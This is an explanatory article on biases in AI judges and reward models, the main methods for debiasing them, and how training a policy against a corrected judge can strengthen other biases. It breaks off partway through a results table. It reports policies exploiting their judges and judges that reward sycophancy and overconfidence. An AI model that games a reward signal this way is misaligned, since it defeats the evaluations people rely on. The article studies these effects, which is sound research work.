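# Why debiased AI judges can pass an audit and still be biased under optimisation

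## AI judges, their biases, and training against their scores

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by another model. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models produce, such as advice, essays and summaries, can't be checked by a program against an answer key. Many judges give higher marks to answers that are long or sound confident, whether or not they are better. Developers correct such biases and usually check the correction on a fixed set of answers. But a model trained or selected to score well with the corrected judge writes different answers from those in the set, and on these the old bias can return, reverse or be replaced by another.

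### Forms and uses

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives instructions, a question and one or more answers, and writes a verdict, such as "the second answer is better" or a grade from 0 to 9. A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to return one number per answer. They usually train it on human comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The predicted chance that answer *a* beats answer *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(score of *b* − score of *a*)), and training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the annotators' choices. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding three points to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit them equally well.

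People use both forms of judge to measure finished models, for instance on a leaderboard, and developers also use the judges' scores to train a model or pick among its drafts. The policy is the model whose answers are being optimised. The true reward is the quality that the judge ought to measure, as distinct from the score it gives. Researchers cannot measure the true reward directly, so they approximate it with accuracy on questions that have known answers, human ratings or a stronger judge's scores. Measuring finished models can also involve some optimisation. A developer who builds ten variants of a model and releases the one with the best leaderboard score has lightly optimised against the leaderboard's judge.

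### Six biases

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "bias" only for verdicts that change with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answers stays the same. A judge that overlooks an arithmetic slip has made an error, but that is not a bias in this sense. Most of the examples below follow the paper's and use the question "Which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11?"

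| Bias | What earns the extra credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words without more content | A wordy "after detailed examination, 0.11 is larger" beats a bare "0.9 is larger" |
| Position | The place of an answer in the prompt | The judge picks the first answer, and picks the first again after someone swaps the two |
| Style | Headings, bold type, lists | A wrong answer under a bold heading beats a right one in plain text |
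| Confident tone | Certainty in the wording | "Undoubtedly 0.11" beats "I think it is 0.9" |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | The user believes 0.11 is larger, and "you are absolutely correct" beats the correction |
| Self-preference | The judge's own authorship | The judge picks its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong one from another model |

Work on several AI judge biases goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023), which described position, length and self-preference biases in prompted judges. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality. Most of their judges favoured whichever answer came first.

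Length bias is harder to measure, because a longer answer is sometimes more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated a preference for completeness from a preference for length. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five judges correctly chose the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs. On the overall measure of length preference, most of the judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones.

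Self-preference is the most disputed of the six. In a comparison of medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. But a judge may also vote for its own answer because the question is too hard for it to tell good answers from bad. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from a comparable model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate that this kind of uncertainty accounts for roughly 90% of measured self-preference.

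### Whether stronger judges are less biased

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested whether these biases fade as judges improve. They compared eight judges, made up of four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They measured accuracy on four datasets but bias on only one, LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 pairs of answers. One probe swapped the order of the two answers and counted the verdicts that changed. Another inserted a fixed string of harmless padding.

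Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax releases' verdicts. The rate for padding fell from 54.7% to roughly 13%. Across the eight judges, more accurate judges tended to have fewer position flips (correlation −0.957).

The stronger judges were less biased, but none was free of bias. Part of the drop in bias comes from comparing a model that can barely judge with models that can, since the smallest Qwen3 was right on 46.3% of the pairs, no better than chance. Among the MiniMax releases, the newest, M2.7, is at the top of the range for position flips. Yang and colleagues claim only an association on one dataset, not a mechanism.

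In a larger comparison, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of answer pairs with human verdicts. It measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half, which ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. Small and cheap judges tended to do worst, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was more biased (0.083) than the two-year-old GPT-4o (0.045). Length bias looked almost absent, since the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. That need not contradict the padding result, because Yang and colleagues changed the length on purpose, whereas Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs and a single set of instructions. The size of a judge's length bias evidently depends on which answers it sees.

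### Optimising against a score

The simplest way to use a judge's scores is best-of-N, which requires no training. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the judge scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N makes the selection stronger.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable from the start. Developers begin from an existing model, the reference policy, and often add a penalty for moving away from it, since a policy that chases the score without restraint can end up writing text that only the judge likes. The quantity to maximise is then

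average score − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the answers that the new policy generates. It is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets how heavily training penalises divergence from the reference policy.

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Each update makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable, within a limit on the size of the step.

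The penalised objective has an exact solution, a standard result that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can no longer help, which means that score − β × log(new probability / reference probability) must be the same for every answer to the prompt. Rearranged, this gives

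new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(score / β),

where the sign ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the sum over all answers so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The plain answer is correct and 40 words long. The padded answer has the same content in 120 words. The confident answer is also 40 words long and sounds certain, but it contains a small mistake. The judge scores answers out of ten and adds half a point too much each for padding and confidence. β is 0.25.

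| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Judge's score | Optimum if the score equalled the true reward | Optimum with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 66% | 21% |
| Padded | 30% | 7.0 | 7.5 | 33% | 76% |
| Confident | 10% | 6.5 | 7.0 | 1% | 3% |

To get the last column, first subtract 7.0 from every score, which changes nothing because a constant cancels in the division. The plain and the confident answer then have a factor of exp(0) = 1, and the padded answer has exp(0.5 / 0.25) = exp(2), about 7.39. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 2.22 and 0.10, which add up to 2.92, and dividing by that sum gives 21%, 76% and 3%. Half a point on a ten-point scale has turned an answer that the model gave three times in ten into one that it gives three times in four. (Average true reward still rises a little, from 6.95 to 6.98, because the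 confident answer with the mistake becomes rarer. Optimising against a biased judge can do some good.)

Best-of-N produces the same kind of shift. With N = 4, it selects a padded answer whenever at least one of the four samples is padded, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, again 76%. With N = 16, it selects a padded answer 99.7% of the time.

The shift depends heavily on β. At β = 1 the padded answer would reach 41%, and at β = 0.1 it would reach 98%. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. A second judge that ranked the three answers identically but spaced its scores twice as far apart would raise the padded answer to 96%, and a test that compares only rankings could not distinguish the two judges.

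Real training runs only approximate this formula. They stop before the optimum, GRPO's rescaling changes the spacing of the scores, and some developers drop the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set β to zero because they saw no performance gain from the penalty. With β at zero, the formula doesn't limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, so the limit comes mainly from the number and size of the training steps.

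### Two distributions

Auditors measure a judge's bias by running it on a fixed collection of prompts and answers, called the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the prompts and the optimised policy's answers to them. Both terms are from Lamparth and colleagues, who cite earlier work on versions of the gap between these distributions for uncorrected judges.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 answers from the reference policy in the example. About 60 will be plain, 30 padded and 10 confident. Their average length is 64 words, and the judge overrates them by 0.20 points on average. After optimisation, about 21 will be plain, 76 padded and 3 confident. The average length is then 101 words, and the same judge, unchanged, overrates the answers by 0.40 points. This is a favourable case because the auditor's answers came from the right model. Many audits use public collections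 that other models wrote, often long before the policy existed.

Rare answers widen the gap. If the reference policy also gives a fourth answer once in 10,000 tries, and the judge, through some quirk, scores it at 9.0, an audit of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of containing it. Its factor in the formula is exp(2 / 0.25) = exp(8), close to 3,000, and it makes up about 9% of the optimised policy's answers.

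Liu and colleagues found that a judge's results on a fixed test set can predict little about what happens when policies are trained against it. They trained several judges to imitate a stronger one. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a score and others did not, but both kinds agreed with the stronger judge about equally well on held-out answers. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges scored highly with their own judge but poorly with the stronger one. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored well with both, but inspection showed that their answers exploited both judges.

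### From reward models to prompted judges

Most experiments on what happens to a corrected judge under optimisation use reward models, which are cheap to run and fit the formula directly. Lamparth and colleagues state their theory for any judge that gives one number per answer, and this includes a prompted judge that writes a grade. A prompted judge that only compares two answers needs a further step. Liu and colleagues took one: in each group of answers that the policy wrote to a prompt, they let the judge compare every answer with every other, and used an answer's share of wins as its score. (Training took roughly six times as long.)

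Carrying results over in this way assumes that the judge's verdicts fit on a single scale, which they may not. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of scores reproduces its choices. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) sets out measures for such cycles, and according to *ELSPR* (2025) even GPT-4 shows them to a significant degree. An answer still has a share of wins in that case, but it depends on which other answers are in the group. The policy writes those too, so the same answer's score drifts during training, whereas the formula treats it as fixed.

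It also assumes that the same features sway both kinds of judge, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one gained a feature such as length and the better one lost it, then counted how many correct verdicts turned wrong. For a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 15.5% for length, 20.4% for formatting, 6.3% for confident tone and 13.7% for sycophancy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a prompted judge, they were 11.2%, 22.1%, 5.9% and 8.1%. Weaker judges of both kinds did much worse, so a result for one judge can't be assumed to hold for another, especially when one favours longer answers and the other shorter ones. A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it has no position bias. Anyone who trains with a pairwise judge has to deal with that bias separately, for example by running every comparison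 in both orders.

The last assumption is that optimisation acts on pairwise verdicts much as it does on scores. The one pairwise experiment that Liu and colleagues ran supports this. The policy trained with the non-reasoning judge again won more and more often with that judge while failing with the stronger one. But they had not corrected any bias in these judges beforehand, so this remains an assumption for corrected pairwise judges.

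## How a judge is debiased and what an audit then measures

Developers can correct a biased judge by changing its instructions, adjusting the numbers it returns, editing its internal computation or retraining it. Some corrections can fail an audit on a fixed set while others pass it by construction, so the meaning of a good result depends on the kind of correction.

### Changing the instructions

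The simplest corrections leave the judge unchanged. To correct for position bias, a developer runs each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and records a tie when the verdicts disagree. For other biases, the developer can add a rubric (a list of criteria to grade separately) or tell the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict (chain-of-thought prompting).

*Judging the Judges* compared corrections of this kind on five judges from April to June 2025. It lists nine strategies, including the uncorrected judge, and its main results cover four: order swapping, a rubric with five criteria, chain-of-thought, and all three combined. One test used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, where human annotators had picked a winner or called a tie. Another used 200 pairs from LLMBar, an adversarial set in which one answer is always better. The table gives the percentage of verdicts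 that matched the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, uncorrected | MT-Bench, swapped | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, uncorrected | LLMBar, swapped | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
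| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 81.0 |

Order swapping raised agreement for every judge on MT-Bench and lowered it for every judge on LLMBar. Several of these changes are within noise, but Flash's gain on MT-Bench and the losses of Pro, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar probably are not. The rule about ties explains much of the difference. The annotators called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs ties, whereas four of the five uncorrected judges each called at most 17. With swapping, those four each called between 51 and 83 ties, some of which matched the human label. On LLMBar, a tie is always wrong. Whether an auditor recommended the correction would therefore have depended on which of the two sets they used.

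Little of this has to do with position bias itself. When both answers were identical, no judge favoured the first slot by more than 0.04, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always picking the first. Swapping the answers mainly caught unstable verdicts.

Agreement with humans can also improve while a bias gets worse. The combined correction raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, the largest gain on that set. But on 50 pairs in which the longer answer only added filler, Claude went from slightly favouring the shorter answer (−0.12) to slightly favouring the longer one (+0.14). GPT-4o went from −0.04 to +0.28, and the preference for length grew in four of the five judges. Claude's preference for markdown formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) also rose from 0.68 to 0.73, although chain-of-thought alone had lowered it to 0.49. With so few pairs, the individual figures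 are rough.

An audit also needs a standard for what an unbiased judge would do. Two human annotators who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, so most of their preference looks like bias, though two annotators are a small sample. All these tests used existing answers, and none involved optimising a policy against a corrected judge.

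### Adjusting the numbers

A developer can also leave the judge and its instructions unchanged and correct its output. An early and influential example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, introduced in 2024 by Dubois and colleagues. AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from several factors, including the difference in length between the two answers, and used it to estimate what each model's win rate would be if that difference were zero. This corrects the win rate on the leaderboard but leaves the individual verdicts as biased as before.

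Huang and colleagues (2025) correct the individual scores of a reward model for length bias. They use LOESS, a method of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points, to estimate the typical score at each length from answers of similar length. The developer then subtracts this typical score from each answer's score. Because the curve can bend, the method also handles a length bias that levels off or steepens as answers get longer.

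The version that is easiest to analyse subtracts a straight line. For this, Lamparth and colleagues define a judge's reliance on a feature. Start with a list of measurable features of an answer, such as length, confidence and quality. Then find the weights for which the weighted sum of the features comes closest to the judge's scores on the audit distribution, in the least-squares sense. The weight of a feature is the judge's reliance on it. In matrix form,

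reliance = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φ × score),

where Φ is the column of an answer's feature values and both averages run over the audit distribution. (The inverse exists only if no feature on the list is redundant.) A single-feature correction is any change to the judge that makes its reliance on one named feature smaller in size. The simplest one subtracts the reliance times the feature from every score.

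### Why the audited reliance falls to zero

Suppose a judge's score is exactly

0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence + quality,

with length in hundreds of words and the other two as ratings. Quality is the true reward here. Length and confidence are spurious features, since changing them while quality stays fixed leaves the true reward the same. The reliances are 0.5, 0.3 and 1. The correction for length subtracts 0.5 × length, which leaves 0.3 × confidence + quality, and the reliances are now 0, 0.3 and 1.

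A 200-word answer with confidence 1 and quality 5 scores 6.3 before the correction and 5.3 after it. A 400-word answer with confidence 3 and quality 4.5 scores 7.4 before and 5.4 after. The worse answer still wins after the correction, but now only because of its higher confidence.

The same thing happens when the score isn't an exact sum. If you subtract one quantity from another, their least-squares weights subtract too. The best fit to length puts a weight of 1 on length and 0 on everything else. Subtracting 0.5 × length therefore lowers the length weight by exactly 0.5 and changes no other weight, however strongly the features correlate. Lamparth and colleagues prove this as a lemma.

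An auditor who repeats the regression on the same answers is therefore only checking the developer's subtraction, because the measured reliance on length will be zero for any judge, good or bad. Two further examples show that this check confirms little else.

The first concerns quality, which in practice nobody can measure well enough to put on the list. Suppose that in the audit set, at any given level of confidence, every extra hundred words goes with 0.4 more quality on average, because fuller answers tend to be better. A regression on length and confidence alone then gives length a weight of 0.9, of which 0.5 is bias and 0.4 is quality. The developer subtracts 0.9 × length, and the auditor finds a reliance of zero. But the corrected score is −0.4 × length + 0.3 × confidence + quality, so the judge prefers the shorter of two equally good and equally confident answers. LOESS has the same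 problem, since its curve follows the whole trend of scores with length and can't separate the part due to quality from the part due to bias.

The second example concerns answers unlike those in the audit set. Suppose the judge adds 0.5 for every hundred words up to 300 and nothing after that, and that all the audit answers have between 100 and 300 words. A correction that subtracts 0.5 for every hundred words is perfect on these answers. But a 500-word answer gains 1.5 for its length and loses 2.5 in the correction, so its score is one point too low. If the judge instead added more than 0.5 per hundred words beyond 300, some of the original bias would remain in longer answers. Lamparth and colleagues therefore treat reliance as a statistic of the judge, the list of features and the set of answers together. The weights change with the set of answers unless the score is an exact weighted sum,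 as in the first example.

(The correction has a side effect even when it works. Removing a term changes the spread of the scores, and for a policy in training that is partly like changing the penalty β.)

A length penalty in the reward uses the same subtraction, but the developer picks the size by hand. Lamparth and colleagues write it as

corrected reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

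where tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. By the additivity above, the penalty lowers the reliance on length by exactly λ per hundred tokens. It reduces the bias only while λ is less than twice the original reliance, and beyond that the corrected judge is more biased against length than it ever was in favour.

Lamparth and colleagues used λ = 4 and λ = 8 with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On the unmodified test pairs of Zhou and colleagues, that model scored the better answer 9.15 points above the worse one on average, so at λ = 4 about 230 extra tokens would cancel that difference. Developers use such a length penalty mainly while training a policy. When Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with it, the answers got shorter as intended, but the policies became overconfident.

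### Editing the activations

Subtracting a function of length requires a formula for length's effect on the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Reward Bias Substitution*, presents a method that instead intervenes inside the reward model. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and computes the score from them in a last step. The method looks for a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the bias.

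To find the direction for length, they collected the activations for correct answers in a concise and a verbose version. They averaged each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one. Call this direction p. For any new answer with activations h, the corrected reward model computes the score from

h − (p · h) p,

which is h without its component along p. The same recipe works for hedging, with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of one version and not the other. For several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to each other and then remove them all.

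Part of this method's success also follows from how it is constructed. The two groups' average activations differed only along p, so the projection makes them equal. If the last step is a weighted sum, as in most reward models, the groups' average scores become equal too. This is guaranteed only for the answers used to compute p. Whether it holds for other answers must be tested, as must the corrected judge's accuracy.

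Fein and colleagues tested length bias on grade-school maths problems. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times, kept one correct and one incorrect solution (171 and 184 words on average), and had the same model pad the correct one to 477 words. A reward model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded, but none of the five they tested did. An older one, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the original solutions but usually picked the correct one once it was padded. Several newer ones picked the correct solution less often once it was padded, sometimes choosing the short incorrect one instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, which may have caused this opposite bias.

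Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. A developer can therefore use this method without first knowing which way the bias runs.

The hedging test used four sets of questions on reasoning and general knowledge. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. The correction reduced both effects in every model. Afterwards, each model favoured direct answers on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged answers where it had ranked them wrongly, which is roughly the desired behaviour. The method did not correct sycophancy or the preference for particular models' writing styles, and Fein and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures either bias.

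These length and hedging results were measured on fixed answers. Fein and colleagues point out that the usual length corrections remove a trend pooled across all prompts, whereas best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt, so a correction that works in the first setting may not work in the second. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested both LOESS and the probe under best-of-N and found failures that had not shown up in the audit on fixed answers.

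### Training the judge on biased examples

Retraining takes more resources than any other correction, but it can cover many biases at once. Zhou and colleagues started from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They had GPT-4o write additional bad answers that combined subtle errors with a tempting feature, such as confident wording or invented citations. For biases that come from an answer's context, such as its position, they altered the prompt instead. GPT-4o also checked that the original better answer was still the best, which removed 11.9% of the new examples.

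The reward models were trained to score the better answer above all the bad ones at once. The prompted judges were trained first to imitate worked examples of careful judging and then using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and a penalty for output in the wrong format.

The audit tested the judges on original and biased pairs covering twelve biases. Each biased pair has an added feature that works against the better answer. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts on the original pairs that become wrong on the biased pairs. All figures are percentages.

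| Judge | Bias examples in training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | No | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Yes | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | No | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Yes | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | No | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 |
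| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Yes | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 |

The sensitivity rate fell by about half for the prompted judge and by more for the reward models. The reward models' training objective changed along with their data, but on Qwen2.5 the new objective without the bias examples only lowered the rate to 30.4%, so the examples accounted for most of the reduction. Results on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, changed by less than a point, while results on the harder JudgeBench dropped by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Adding bias examples to the prompted judge's training data until there were as many biased pairs as ordinary ones didn't lower its sensitivity further, and its agreement on a third benchmark fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

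However, the two accuracy columns show that all three retrained judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate on the biased version of the pairs than on the version without the added features. A judge that ignored those features would be about equally accurate on both. Zhou and colleagues present the difference as robustness, but a likelier explanation, at least in part, is that the judges learned to treat a confident tone or a citation as a sign of the worse answer, because it always was in the training examples that GPT-4o wrote. The biased pairs aren't just easier, since judges trained without those examples did much worse on them. If this happened, a good answer with a citation would now score lower than the same answer without one. The sensitivity rate cannot reveal this reversed bias, because it only counts correct verdicts that become wrong. Zhou and colleagues used GRPO to train the judges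 but did not train a policy against them, so there is no evidence yet of what such a policy would learn to write.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed their training data to avoid this trap. They added claims such as "90% of people choose B" to exam questions and made the claims right half the time, so that a model gains nothing on average by following or defying them. The accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, under misleading claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. The order of the options, which the training had not targeted, still affected its accuracy. On the validation questions, the trained model was right 87.8% of the time when the correct option came first and 63.0% when it came second, a much narrower gap than before training (92.3% and 41.0%). The model was choosing between two options, not scoring another model's answers, so the result supports this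 way of building training data more than it supports any particular judge.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge in three stages. The judge first learns to apply an explicit rubric. It then learns from pairs of verdicts on the same answers, in which the preferred verdict stays the same when the order, length or formatting changes and the rejected verdict does not. Finally, reinforcement learning with GRPO rewards it for giving consistent results whether it grades answers one at a time or compares them. After training, the 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% for the starting model. Its individual grades agreed with its comparisons 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%.

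These are real improvements, but agreement and consistency are indirect evidence about bias. The results don't show how much the judge's preference for length or for the first answer changed. Leaving out the second stage, which was meant to remove such biases, reduced agreement by only 1.1 points. Yang, Feng and colleagues recommend the judge as a source of rewards for training other models based on its RewardBench results, but they did not train a policy against it.

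In 2025, another group published a method that trains a second model, a reasoning-based bias detector, instead of the judge. The detector looks for signs of bias in the judge's verdict and prompts the judge to reconsider, so the method works even when a developer cannot change the judge's weights. Wang and colleagues object that the method adds computation to every verdict and that its effectiveness is limited by the quality of the detector.

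### Where a fixed audit is enough

Fixed audits are still useful when the answers to be judged already exist. Suppose a company wants a judge to sort an archive of 10,000 answers to customers by quality. The answers were written before anyone thought of using a judge, so none were written to please it, and no new ones will be added. Only the judge's performance on the archive matters, so a random sample from the archive is the right audit set. If the corrected judge shows little length bias on the sample, it will show little on the archive, apart from sampling error. In *Judging the Judges*, 400 pairs were enough to estimate agreement to within about five percentage points.

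The sample has to come from the archive. Order swapping had opposite results on MT-Bench and LLMBar, even without optimisation. A correction that helps on a public benchmark with many ties can do harm on a collection with few.

If the company uses the ranking to publish only the 50 highest-scoring answers, it is selecting much as best-of-N does, and answers that the judge overrates will be more common among the 50 than in the archive. A low average bias over the whole archive is therefore weak evidence that the judge's bias is low on those 50. But the answers already exist, so people can read all 50 before publication.

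## When removing one bias strengthens another

The example with the plain, padded and confident answers also shows how a correction can make an untouched bias do more damage. Optimisation against the biased judge cut the probability of the confident answer, which contains a small mistake, from 10% to 3%. If a developer completely removes the judge's bias towards padding, all three answers score 7.0. Because the scores are equal, optimisation leaves the policy at the reference probabilities. This returns the confident answer to 10% and gives an average true reward of 6.95, compared with 6.98 under the biased judge.

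The judge still overrates confidence by half a point, but padded answers, which were correct, no longer take share from the confident one. The correction changes a spurious feature it did not target and brings no gain in true reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. The effect grows with the remaining bias. If the judge overrated confidence by a full point, removing the bias towards padding would raise the confident answer's share from 21% to 45% and lower the true reward from 6.90 to 6.77.

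### Why other features move

The direction of such a shift depends on how the features go together in the policy's own answers. Suppose a developer lowers every score by a small amount ε per unit of length. In the formula for the optimal policy, this multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−ε × length / β), up to the usual rescaling. For small ε, the result is

change in average confidence ≈ −(ε / β) × covariance of length and confidence,

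where the covariance runs over the policy's answers to the same prompt. It is positive if the longer answers tend to be more confident and negative if the shorter ones do. Lamparth and colleagues work through a case with normally distributed features, in which the relation is exact for corrections of any size.

A length correction therefore makes a policy more confident only if its short answers are the confident ones, and would make it less confident if its long answers were.

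The reasoning about confidence also applies to true reward, which can fall when a length bias is corrected. Extra words earn nothing by themselves, but if longer answers contain more content on average, a policy that moves towards shorter ones loses some of that content. Spurious features such as length are partly informative in this sense, which is likely one reason judges learn to favour them.

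The judge's weight on confidence doesn't appear in the formula and matters only indirectly, through the answers the policy already gives. At the optimum, confidence would therefore drift even if the judge gave it no weight, as long as the short answers were the confident ones. Lamparth and colleagues describe substitution as redirected optimisation pressure, which suggests, by contrast, that the policy becomes more confident because the judge rewards confidence.

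Training with GRPO can strengthen the remaining biases more directly. GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group, so removing one source of variation increases the effect of the others. Suppose that length, quality and confidence vary independently within a group and shift the scores with standard deviations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The overall standard deviation is then about 0.99, and an answer one standard deviation more confident than average gains 0.3 / 0.99, or 0.30, after the division. Without the length term, the overall standard deviation falls to 0.58 and the same answer gains 0.51. Each update now pushes both confidence and quality about 1.7 times as hard, so the policy may end up better or worse, depending on which of the two it can change more easily.

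### How this differs from overoptimisation

A policy can get worse when it optimises too hard against a flawed judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised policies against those models, and scored the results with the gold model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then declines.

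For reinforcement learning, the curve they fitted is

gold score = d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A developer who knew where the peak was could avoid the harm by stopping there.

Overoptimisation can be detected by comparing different amounts of optimisation against the same judge, but detecting substitution requires comparing the original and corrected judges at the same amount of optimisation. In the example with half-point biases, no amount of optimisation against the original judge lowers the true reward. As β shrinks, the probability of the padded answer approaches 100% and the true reward approaches 7.0. The loss comes entirely from the correction. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the corrected judge scores all three answers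 equally and the policy is therefore the same at every β.

In real training runs the two are harder to separate. A correction changes the spread of the scores, so two runs with the same β can end at different distances from the reference policy. It can also leave overoptimisation in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward. Adding a length correction changed the win rates a policy could reach at a given divergence from the reference policy, but it did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

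### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

The most direct test of substitution comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who trained policies with and without a length penalty. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the judge was the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They ran GRPO for 600 steps, with β at 0.02, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. For each prompt, the policy generated four answers of at most 256 tokens. The length penalty λ was 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four random seeds per setting, for twelve runs in total.

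They then measured the length of each policy's answers to 50 held-out UltraFeedback prompts. To measure confidence, they gave each policy 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a sycophancy test in which the user questions an answer the policy has just given.

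The table shows averages over the four seeds, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence is uninformative. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
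| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
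| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
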